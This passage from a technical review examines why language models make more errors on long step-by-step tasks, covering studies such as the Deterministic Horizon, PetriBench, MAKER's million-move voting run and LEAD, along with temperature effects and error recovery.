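The likely reason is that the average combines very different cases. If half the cases had a constant accuracy of 99% per step and the other half 80%, the average would be 64% after five steps and 19% after 95, almost exactly what the study found. The hard cases fail early, so most of those still correct at 95 steps are easy ones. A curve averaged over many models therefore can't show how the error rate of any one model changes.

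Steps also varied greatly in difficulty. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher for procedures that used only addition or only subtraction than for those that used only multiplication or only division. Some multiplication procedures produced numbers larger than 10¹⁹⁰, and answers had to match to three decimal places. Late steps in such a procedure can be much harder than early ones because the numbers have grown, even if the model follows instructions just as well.

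In the experiment on older results, average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could draw on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one. The number of steps stayed the same, so length can't explain the drop. A model has to find the right earlier value among several similar ones, so it can pick the wrong value as well as make an arithmetic error.

Panda and colleagues also found that many runs ended early. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of replies with a readable final answer fell by about 25 percentage points on average, and by 61 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Traces with fewer steps than the procedure required also became more common. Even if all the additional missing answers would have been correct, they would account for only 25 of the 43 points by which average accuracy fell. Most models therefore also gave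 more wrong answers on longer procedures, but part of the decline comes from runs that never finished.

A short trace doesn't always mean that the model gave up. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often answered very early without writing out the intermediate steps, so readers can't tell from its text how many steps it carried out internally.

### A horizon of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion than the 2,176 additions would suggest. In their main puzzle, a model has to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, from 1 to 60. The model has to list its swaps and write the order after each one. A program then applies the listed swaps to the starting order and checks whether they produce the target order.

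GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily with depth:

| Depth of the puzzle | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% |

Across the twelve models tested, the depth at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for OpenAI's o3-mini. It was 22 for GPT-4o and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling models to take as many steps as needed improved accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 by only about one percentage point, while giving them access to a solver helped far more.

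To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate grows in a straight line with the number of steps:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ is the rate at which attention to the state decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of what it has written. The data determine only the ratio γ/L. For GPT-4o, the fitted values give an error rate of 0.02 + 0.001 × d, which is about 2% at the start, 4.2% at step 22 and 5% at step 30. If we add up these rates over a whole run, the chance of completing d steps without error is at most about

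e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

For 30 steps, this gives 35%, close to the 34% that GPT-4o achieved. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the same calculation would give 55%, and the 50% horizon would be about 35 steps instead of 22. The team also fitted a constant rate directly to GPT-4o's results, and it matched them clearly less well than a rising rate did.

That is evidence that the error rate differs between puzzles of different depths, but not necessarily that it changes within a single run. Guo's team inferred the rate from how often the model solved puzzles of depth 5 and depth 25, rather than estimating it at step 5 and step 25 of the same puzzle. Deeper puzzles also tend to have more items. No eight-item puzzle needs more than 28 swaps, so every puzzle deeper than that has 12 or 16 items. A model could produce much the same curve if its error rate were constant throughout each run but higher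 with 16 items than with eight.

The researchers acknowledge this overlap and point to other tasks in which length varied while the size of the state stayed fixed. GPT-4o had similar horizons on those tasks. This suggests that larger states are not the main reason for the short horizons, but a high constant error rate can also produce a short horizon. To show that the error rate rises during a run, they would need to measure accuracy at different steps, using only runs that were correct up to that step.

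One of their measurements, of individual steps, found that models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed a wrong one. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but it could also arise because harder puzzles contain more errors throughout. The running-total experiment provides better evidence because it rewrote the histories to change the errors while keeping the task the same.

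### Comparing 31 swaps with 2,176 additions

The two horizons differ by a factor of about 70, and the gap would be larger if both models had to meet the same success rate, since GPT-5 had to succeed 80% of the time and o3-mini only 50%. The two results are still compatible because the tasks and models differ.

The swap puzzle requires the model to find a sequence of moves, whereas the running-total prompt gives it the whole plan. Repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target would have solved every puzzle. This method always gives a shortest solution, because each swap puts one more pair in the right order. But the prompt did not mention it, and a model that searched for a solution in some other way could fail even if it carried out every step correctly. In a sample of 2,847 failed runs from all the tasks, 21% stopped before reaching the target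 and 11% went round in circles. These failures may result from a poor plan as much as from losing track of the state.

The model also has more to keep track of. After each swap, it must correctly write out the order of up to 16 items, while a running total is a single number of a few digits. And it can't divide the work as easily as it can split a long sum into independent parts, because the next useful swap depends on the current order.

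Many of the models were also old, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The newest was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GPT-5, which was far ahead of the others in the addition test, was not included, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini ran at medium reasoning effort. But age can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies. It could sum more than 100 words with 80% accuracy, but its accuracy on the swap puzzles was 50% at a depth of 29.

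Search and large states don't fully explain the gap either. Guo and colleagues used four other artificial tasks that only require following given rules: stepping through a finite automaton, doing a chain of arithmetic, evaluating a logic circuit and tracing a short program. GPT-4o's horizons on them were 21, 24, 23 and 19 steps. The automaton had only 4, 8 or 16 states, so the model had very little to remember and nothing to search for. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, which probably explains part of why its horizons were so short. But on automata that ran for 10 to 100 steps, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were correct only 45% and 41% of the time.

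These results are hard to reconcile with those from the long sums unless being able to split up the work matters a great deal or the prompts and settings explain the difference. Researchers could test this by running both tasks on the same models with the same prompts and reasoning effort.

### Attention as a proposed cause

Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention. At each step, the model has to find the current state among everything it has written so far. In their account, the model's attention spreads over more tokens as the trace gets longer, so the tokens that record the state receive a smaller share and the right state becomes harder to pick out. They don't attribute the errors to a lack of memory, because they estimate that one attention layer of a model the size of GPT-4o could distinguish vastly more states than the puzzles contain.

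The team measured the entropy of attention, or how widely it is spread, in five open models. Entropy increased by at least 0.023 bits per step, and accuracy was lower when entropy was higher, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But entropy increases and accuracy falls as a run gets longer, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Some of the increase in entropy is inevitable because later tokens have more text to attend to. The team calculated that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their theory has to explain. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention to the tokens that hold the state, but they did not measure that loss separately.

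The main evidence for the claim that the limit lies in the architecture comes from an attempt to remove it by training. Guo's group trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,000 puzzle solutions, each the shortest possible. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of depth 10 or less, but by only 0.9 points on those deeper than 20. This suggests that a modest amount of training doesn't help much with long runs. The experiment can't rule out that more or different training would help, since it covered one small model and a fairly small set of examples.

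Other evidence counts against a general ceiling of about 30 steps. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to track an object with 60 possible orientations did so through all 128 rotations when they wrote down each orientation. These transformers learned only one task, but they have the same basic architecture as general-purpose models, and they tracked more possible states than the 16 in the automata on which GPT-4o failed. Transformers can therefore learn to track a state for more than 30 steps, whatever limits general-purpose models on the automata.

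Two further observations don't identify the cause. Among four open models, the horizon grew roughly with the square root of the network's width, from 19 or 20 steps in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to 28 steps in those with 70 to 72 billion. A rule based on total parameters fits equally well, so the data don't show which feature of a larger model helps. Reducing the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its horizon, but its traces averaged only about 1,400 tokens and would rarely have exceeded the smaller window. This result rules out a lack of space in the context window, but it doesn't show that attention is responsible.

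The smaller models' accuracy fell even when their histories had been healed and contained no mistakes. An attention problem would produce the same kind of decline, so it is a plausible cause, but the experiments so far have not changed attention itself and observed the effect on errors.

### Frontier models in September 2026

The newest figures come from *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026). A Petri net is a diagram used to model systems such as factories and computer networks. It has places, which hold counters, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire if its input places hold enough counters. Firing removes some of those counters and adds counters to the transition's output places. The state of the net is the number of counters in each place.

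PetriBench has 1,600 questions at each of three difficulty levels, which the models answered without tools. In a quarter of the questions, the models had to find the smallest number of firings that brings enough counters to a chosen place. In another quarter, they had to count the different states the net can reach within three firings. The rest are yes-or-no questions about the net's long-term behaviour, such as whether it can get stuck. Random guessing would score about 25% overall.

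The questions about the smallest number of firings are the closest to a long run. The correct answer is between 20 and 50 at the easy level, between 80 and 110 at the medium level and between 140 and 170 at the hard level. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and reasoning effort | All questions: easy / medium / hard | Fewest firings: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7 / 52.5 / 31.3 | 77.5 / 48.8 / 9.0 |
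| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 92.9 / 81.4 / 59.8 | 86.8 / 68.2 / 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4 / 90.9 / 77.8 | 91.8 / 81.5 / 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7 / 83.8 / 71.7 | 82.0 / 64.8 / 54.8 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 95.3 / 80.9 / 56.5 | 99.8 / 94.8 / 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 96.8 / 74.5 / 41.3 | 98.5 / 74.2 / 7.8 |

Grok 4.6 found the correct minimum in 74% of cases that required 140 firings or more, even though it had to search for the route itself. That result is hard to reconcile with a general limit of about 30 steps on unaided reasoning. How reliable a model looks can also depend on how much it reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hardest of these questions rose from 9% to 53% when it reasoned more. But more effort did not always help. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 36.8% on the same questions at medium effort and only 7.8% at high effort.

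Grok's accuracy also fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. It solved 94.8% of problems with about 95 firings and 74% of those with about 155, where a constant error rate per firing would predict about 92%. But the hard nets were larger, averaging 218 places compared with 132 at the medium level, and contained more irrelevant structure, so the longer problems were also harder at each step, as with the swap puzzles. PetriBench also never gives the model a procedure to follow, so its scores depend on both planning and execution.

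Koussios and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 2,960 wrong answers by the earliest mistake in the reasoning. On the questions about the smallest number of firings, most failures began with an error in reading the net or applying its rules, such as overlooking a connection or recording the wrong number of counters. Across all the tasks, the sample contained about as many of these errors at higher reasoning effort, but fewer failures of search and inference. This suggests that extra reasoning improves search and inference more than it improves reading the net and applying its rules. However, the sample included at most three failures for each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and answer type, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes either kind of mistake.

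## Random slips, systematic errors and what voting can repair

A *random slip* is an error that appears in some samples of a step while the correct step stays the most probable. A *systematic error* is one to which the model gives a higher probability than the correct step. Taking more samples helps only with slips. If a model gets a step wrong in one sample out of ten, another sample will usually be correct, but if a wrong step has the highest probability, another sample will often repeat it. Both kinds of error can lower a benchmark score by the same amount, so an error rate doesn't show whether more samples would help.

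### One step, chosen in different ways

Suppose a model has to choose between two pegs for a disk. In one position it gives the right peg a probability of 0.9, and in another only 0.4. The table shows how often each way of choosing leads to the right peg, assuming that the draws are independent:

| Way of choosing | Right peg has 0.9 | Right peg has 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One draw at temperature 1 | 90% | 40% |
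| One draw at temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 30.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Majority of 3 draws at temperature 1 | 97.2% | 35.2% |
| Majority of 11 draws at temperature 1 | 99.97% | 24.7% |
| Majority of 101 draws at temperature 1 | Almost 100% | 2% |

When a model gives the correct output a probability of 0.9, errors come only from random sampling. Greedy decoding removes them, and voting over many samples removes nearly all of them. If the correct output has a probability of only 0.4 and a wrong one is more likely, the error lies in the distribution itself. Lowering the temperature or adding votes then makes the result worse, because both favour the most probable output.

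A probability of the right answer below one half doesn't always mean a systematic error. If a model had to choose among three pegs and gave the right one a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, the right peg would still be the most likely choice, so greedy decoding would choose it, and so would a large enough vote.

Voting and greedy decoding can also disagree when a model reasons before it chooses. Voting counts the final choices, so different lines of reasoning that lead to the same choice add together. Greedy decoding follows a single line, which may end in a mistake that most samples would avoid.

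### Temperature and exact tasks

Several results described earlier suggest that random slips don't cause most errors in exact tasks. If they did, greedy decoding would remove most of those errors. But DeepSeek-R1 started failing the Tower of Hanoi with one fewer disk at temperature zero than with ordinary sampling, and accuracy on the running-total task declined in much the same way with and without sampling.

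Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested the effect of temperature directly. The 240 problems were either short chains of assignments ("a=3, b=2, c=a+b, d=c+1") or expressions such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7. Three small or older models had to reply with only the final number. They answered each problem once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures:

| Model | Greedy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
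|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| OLMoE-7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |

Mixtral and Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, while OLMoE had only learned to predict text. Grover concludes that instruction training protects a model from the effects of temperature, but the evidence is thin because OLMoE was the only model without it and its decline amounts to about five problems out of 240. The scoring program may also sometimes have scored a number copied from the question, since it took the first whole number in each reply as the answer and OLMoE almost always added other text.

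The results under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, are more informative. Mixtral still got about 70% of the problems wrong and Qwen 88%, so most of their errors came from the models' output distributions. But these models had to answer without written reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how temperature affects a reasoning model that works through each step.

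### Why temperature zero doesn't always give the same text

Even without a random draw, the same prompt often produces different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, and receiving 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

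The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of additions depends on the size of the batch. The server's load can therefore change the last digits of a model's probabilities. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

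Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the tokens a small Qwen model chose when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Only 62 of the 32,640 choices changed, and in each of those the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up.

But a single changed token can alter the rest of a text. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, which used a less precise number format, 53.8% of the outputs differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training that widened the gap between the top two tokens reduced this to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

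Number formats and stored calculations can also change a model's output. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two common 16-bit number formats and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and benchmark. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces further differences to servers that reuse stored calculations for the start of a prompt. These differences appear even when the server handles one request at a time.

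Long chains of thought give such differences more chances to occur. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation across the combinations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both standard deviations fell to zero with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. In one example, the replies diverged at a point where the next word had a 46.65% probability of being "have" and a 46.64% probability of being "know".

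Operators can make their servers deterministic, but this slows them down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output reduced the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why operators use such modes mainly for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

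Rounding rarely changes a Hanoi move directly. If the right peg has a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, rounding differences are too small to reverse their order. But they can decide a step on which the model is almost evenly split, or change a harmless choice of words that then affects later steps. Getting the same reply twice at temperature zero is not evidence that it is correct, since a systematic error repeats too.

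### When a familiar answer is easier to reach

Some systematic errors depend on features of the answer that play no part in the procedure. The clearest early evidence comes from shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that models decode such messages more accurately when the answer is a likely piece of text. When GPT-4 went badly wrong, it sometimes replaced the correct answer with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

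*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) examined this effect in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. The prompt explained the cipher and showed how to decode a message one letter at a time. The answers were seven-letter strings, ranging from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". All the main tests used temperature zero.

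On a cipher that shifts each letter by 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings but only 26% of the least probable ones, although the rule was the same for both. It did almost perfectly on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

Accuracy also generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, since a shift of 25 backwards is the same as a shift of 1 forwards. Some errors followed a clear pattern, with GPT-4 moving a letter by the shorter distance but in the wrong direction. A shift of 13 takes the most steps in either direction, yet GPT-4 did better on it than on neighbouring shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, because internet forums often use that shift to hide spoilers.

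The probability of the answer also affected what GPT-4 did with letters it had already written. It got at least one letter wrong in 84 of 100 probable words, but still gave the right word in 55 of those cases. With improbable strings, it decoded all the letters correctly 16 times, but then gave a different final answer in nine of those cases.

Prabhakar and colleagues also report that GPT-4's accuracy for a shift of 13 was 30.0% at temperature zero and 0.33% at temperature 1. These figures are hard to reconcile with the range of 26% to 70% above, so they are better evidence that random sampling lowered accuracy than of how much it did. Even without random sampling, most answers were wrong. Temperature affects only the final distribution over tokens, while some of the errors arise in the calculations that produce it.

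The study calls this "noisy reasoning". The errors look random from one word to the next, but with greedy decoding the model will nearly always repeat the same error on the same word. Errors scattered unpredictably over a long run may likewise be systematic at each step where they occur, in which case voting would not remove them.

Training for reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on the same kind of cipher. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. These models are long out of date, but the studies explain why a model might do worse on an unusual Hanoi position than on a familiar one under the same rule.

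### A million moves with a vote on each

MAKER is a system designed to remove random slips from very long runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, introduced it in November 2025 and tested it on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

MAKER sends a separate request for each move. Each request contains the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the current position and the same procedure as in the three-disk example, except that disk 1 goes round the pegs in the opposite direction. The previous move shows whether disk 1 should move next.

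The model outputs a move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program copies these into the next request. The request leaves out the rest of the run, so a record of earlier mistakes can't cause self-conditioning.

For each move, the program collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is independent and right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. The last assumption is the worst case, because a rival is less likely to win if the wrong votes are spread over several answers.

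Consider any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains j wrong votes, it must contain j + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j

Now reverse every vote. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p / (1 − p))^k, whatever the value of j. Every winning sequence for the right answer has such a mirror image, so the right answer wins (p / (1 − p))^k times as often as the wrong one. The probability that it wins is therefore

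P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With k = 3, this raises an accuracy of 90% to 99.86%, but lowers one of 40% to 22.9%. Over the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the chance of a faultless run is then:

| Lead required (k) | 99% of votes right | 99.9% of votes right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | Practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
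| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead k by 1 makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the run. Reaching a lead of three also takes few replies at this accuracy, just over three per move on average.

The calculation depends on voting after every move. If each reply covered m moves, a vote would count as right only if all m were right. The cost for a given lead grows in proportion to 1 / p^(m−1), according to the study's formula. At 99% accuracy per move, replies of 100 moves would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and replies of 1,000 moves by about 23,000.

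Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. The rates hardly changed with more disks. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest expected cost among the proprietary models. They calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough for a 95% chance of success. The first vote on each move used temperature 0 and the others 0.1. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

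### Evidence that the Hanoi errors were mostly slips

The formula requires the votes to be independent, so Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. It did not get any step wrong both times. Systematic errors would have recurred, so almost all the errors in that sample must have been random slips.

In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. To reduce such cases, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these are signs of confusion, and requests another. The model was wrong in about 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

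One overlong reply shows the kind of confusion this rule catches. The model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then counted several moves as legal when the procedure should leave only one, and kept going over the same position until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

The format check also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This catches some copying errors, but it doesn't test whether the move is correct. It is a modest form of outside checking, so voting alone did not produce the faultless run.

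The hardest move was number 10,241, which took 18 votes. The correct move was disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1. In the wrong replies, the model read the list of disks on peg 2 from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and placed disk 13 on it. Some of these replies put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end. The program counted these as different answers, which made it harder for the wrong move to win.

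### Hard steps in Checker Jumping

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026) tests the same approach on Checker Jumping. This puzzle takes 195 moves with 13 checkers of each colour, far fewer than the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. The prompt again supplied a complete method for choosing each move. Voting still failed on some puzzles because the errors were concentrated on a few steps.

Pushkin and Abbé sampled each step of the solutions many times. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few once there were at least 12 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 also had steps with error rates above 50% when there were 15 checkers.

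A single hard step can make voting fail. Suppose a model gets 194 of 195 steps right with probability 0.999 and the remaining step, which has a single rival answer, with probability 0.4. With k = 3, it would finish without error in only 23% of runs, although MAKER's formula predicts almost certain success when given the model's average accuracy of 99.6%. Raising k to 5 would reduce the success rate to 12%.

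The errors were simple. On its hardest steps, o4-mini usually lost one checker when it copied a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Most of o4-mini's mistakes came from writing down the new position rather than choosing the move. The opposite was true in the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number and is easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares, but did not test this.

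Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, so the difficulty of a step does not depend only on the puzzle. A vote among several models might avoid errors that would win a vote among repeated answers from one model.

### Looking ahead from nearby positions

LEAD stands for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition. It tries to get past a hard step by approaching it from more than one starting point:

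1. The model predicts the next step several times in separate requests. If all the predictions agree, the program accepts the step.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight steps, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one.
3. The program discards any continuation that contradicts a step it has already accepted, and asks for another.
4. Each remaining continuation gives one vote for the current step. The program collects votes until one answer leads by three.

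A model's accuracy on a step can depend heavily on where it starts writing. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers, the model was right 50% of the time when that step was the first it had to write, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. An error can therefore be systematic in one context but not in another, which can be detected by changing the prompt but not by repeating it.

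The table compares one reply per step, a vote on each step with a lead of three, and LEAD. Each figure is the percentage of puzzles solved, in 50 runs:

| Model | Checkers of each colour | One reply per step | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
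| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |

Using o4-mini, LEAD also solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers. It solved 100% of those with 15 checkers and 80% of those with 17 using GPT-5.2, and 60% of those with 16 using Qwen3-235B.

With voting, GPT-5.2's success rate doesn't fall steadily as the puzzles get longer. The model solved 20% of the 195-move puzzles, 100% of the 224-move puzzles and 96% of the 288-move puzzles. A constant error rate per move can't produce this pattern, but it can result from a few hard steps that appear only at some puzzle sizes.

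Ordinary voting did better than LEAD for Qwen3-235B with 14 checkers, and looking ahead slightly increased o4-mini's errors on easy steps. But on hard steps, combining starting points mattered most. With 13 checkers, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% without the extra steps of lookahead, and to zero when the program used only the current position as a starting point.

The method also depends on the first predictions disagreeing. If they all contain the same error, the program accepts it and never looks ahead. This would have happened often in the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, so Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of initial predictions to 70, drawn from a prepared pool. The results for those sizes therefore come from a setup adjusted to known error rates.

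LEAD also has the drawback of using more tokens than voting. On a 13-checker puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens with LEAD and 1.5 million with voting. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million tokens with LEAD, or roughly 135,000 per move.

A length check is simpler than voting and might have caught many of these errors, because a program can detect that a board has lost or gained a checker without knowing the correct move. MAKER's format check does much the same for Hanoi disks, but the voting system in the comparison did not include MAKER's rules for discarding suspicious replies. The experiment therefore shows the limits of voting more clearly than those of MAKER as a whole.

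### What the vote needs, and who divides the task

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives the condition informally: at every step, a correct answer must be likely to appear, and no wrong answer may be more likely. High average accuracy doesn't satisfy this condition, because a single step that fails it can end the run. The replies must also be reasonably independent, and the program must detect when two of them mean the same thing, which is easy for a move written as three numbers but harder for a paragraph of legal analysis.

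In both puzzles, before the model received its first request, the researchers had decided what counted as a step, supplied the method, and written the program that carried the position from one request to the next. They could also calculate every correct move in advance, which let them measure error rates and choose settings before a run. A model that writes one long trace has none of this support. MAKER's run is strong evidence that a model can apply a simple rule reliably in over a million short requests, but not that one sampled text of a million moves would be correct.

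In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let the model divide the task. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again on the results. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. There are well-known ways to split up multiplication, but the researchers leave open which other tasks a model could divide into steps small enough for voting to work.

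## Whether a run can recover from a wrong step

Voting keeps many wrong steps out of a run. But a run that contains a wrong step can still end correctly if the model *recovers*, meaning that it returns to the correct state after the error. LeCun's formula leaves out this possibility. In the running-total task, for example, a model that wrote 67 when the total should have been 57 recovers if it later subtracts the extra 10.

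To recover deliberately from a wrong step, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and restore the state, including everything it has since calculated from the faulty value. A model that manages one of these can still fail at the next.

### Accuracy with a repair rate

Suppose that each step turns a correct state into a wrong one with probability q, and a wrong state back into the correct one with probability r. If aₜ is the probability that the state is correct after t steps, then

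aₜ₊₁ = (1 − q) × aₜ + r × (1 − aₜ)

Accuracy stops changing when aₜ₊₁ equals aₜ, which happens at

a* = r / (q + r)

For a run that starts in the correct state, the probability after t steps is

aₜ = a* + (1 − a*) × (1 − q − r)ᵗ

If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula, and accuracy falls to zero. With any positive repair rate, it levels off. For an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 9% per step, the limit is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%:

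| Steps | State is correct | No error so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.5% | 90.4% |
| 69 | 90.0% | 50% |
| 196 | 90.0% | 14% |
| 1,023 | 90.0% | 0.003% |

The level can also be very low. If the repair rate were 0.1% instead of 9%, accuracy would level off at about 9%.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for a simpler case, in which a model answers a question again after seeing only its latest answer. The equation closely predicted how the accuracy of eight models changed over five rounds. In a long run, the repair rate may fall over time, because a second error can occur before the model has repaired the first, and two errors are usually harder to repair than one.

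### Runs in which every step counts

Repair helps only if the final state is what matters. For a faithful execution, the last column of the table still applies.

Even when only the final state matters, some actions can't be undone, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore adds a third state, permanent failure, to the model. Each step spent in a wrong state has a probability b of causing it. The paper sets q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 for illustration. With a repair rate of 20% per step, a run has a 59% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps, compared with 11% without repair. After 1,000 steps, the chance is below 1% even with repair. Repair still greatly slows the decline in accuracy, but accuracy no longer levels off.

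*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) applied both standards to the same runs. Ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request built on code the agent had already written. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results. On average, they finished with fully correct code in 51% of attempts. In just under 40% of attempts, they also got every request right the first time and never broke earlier work.

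The stricter figure is close to what LeCun's formula predicts. The agents introduced errors in 3% to 6% of requests, which would give a success rate of 29% to 54% over 20 requests. The measured rates ranged from 28% to 56%. Repairs added only 10 to 15 percentage points, since the agents eventually fixed 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

### Noticing the mistake

Models often fail to correct errors in their own replies that they can correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models without extended reasoning by placing the same errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. On average, the models' success rate was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%.

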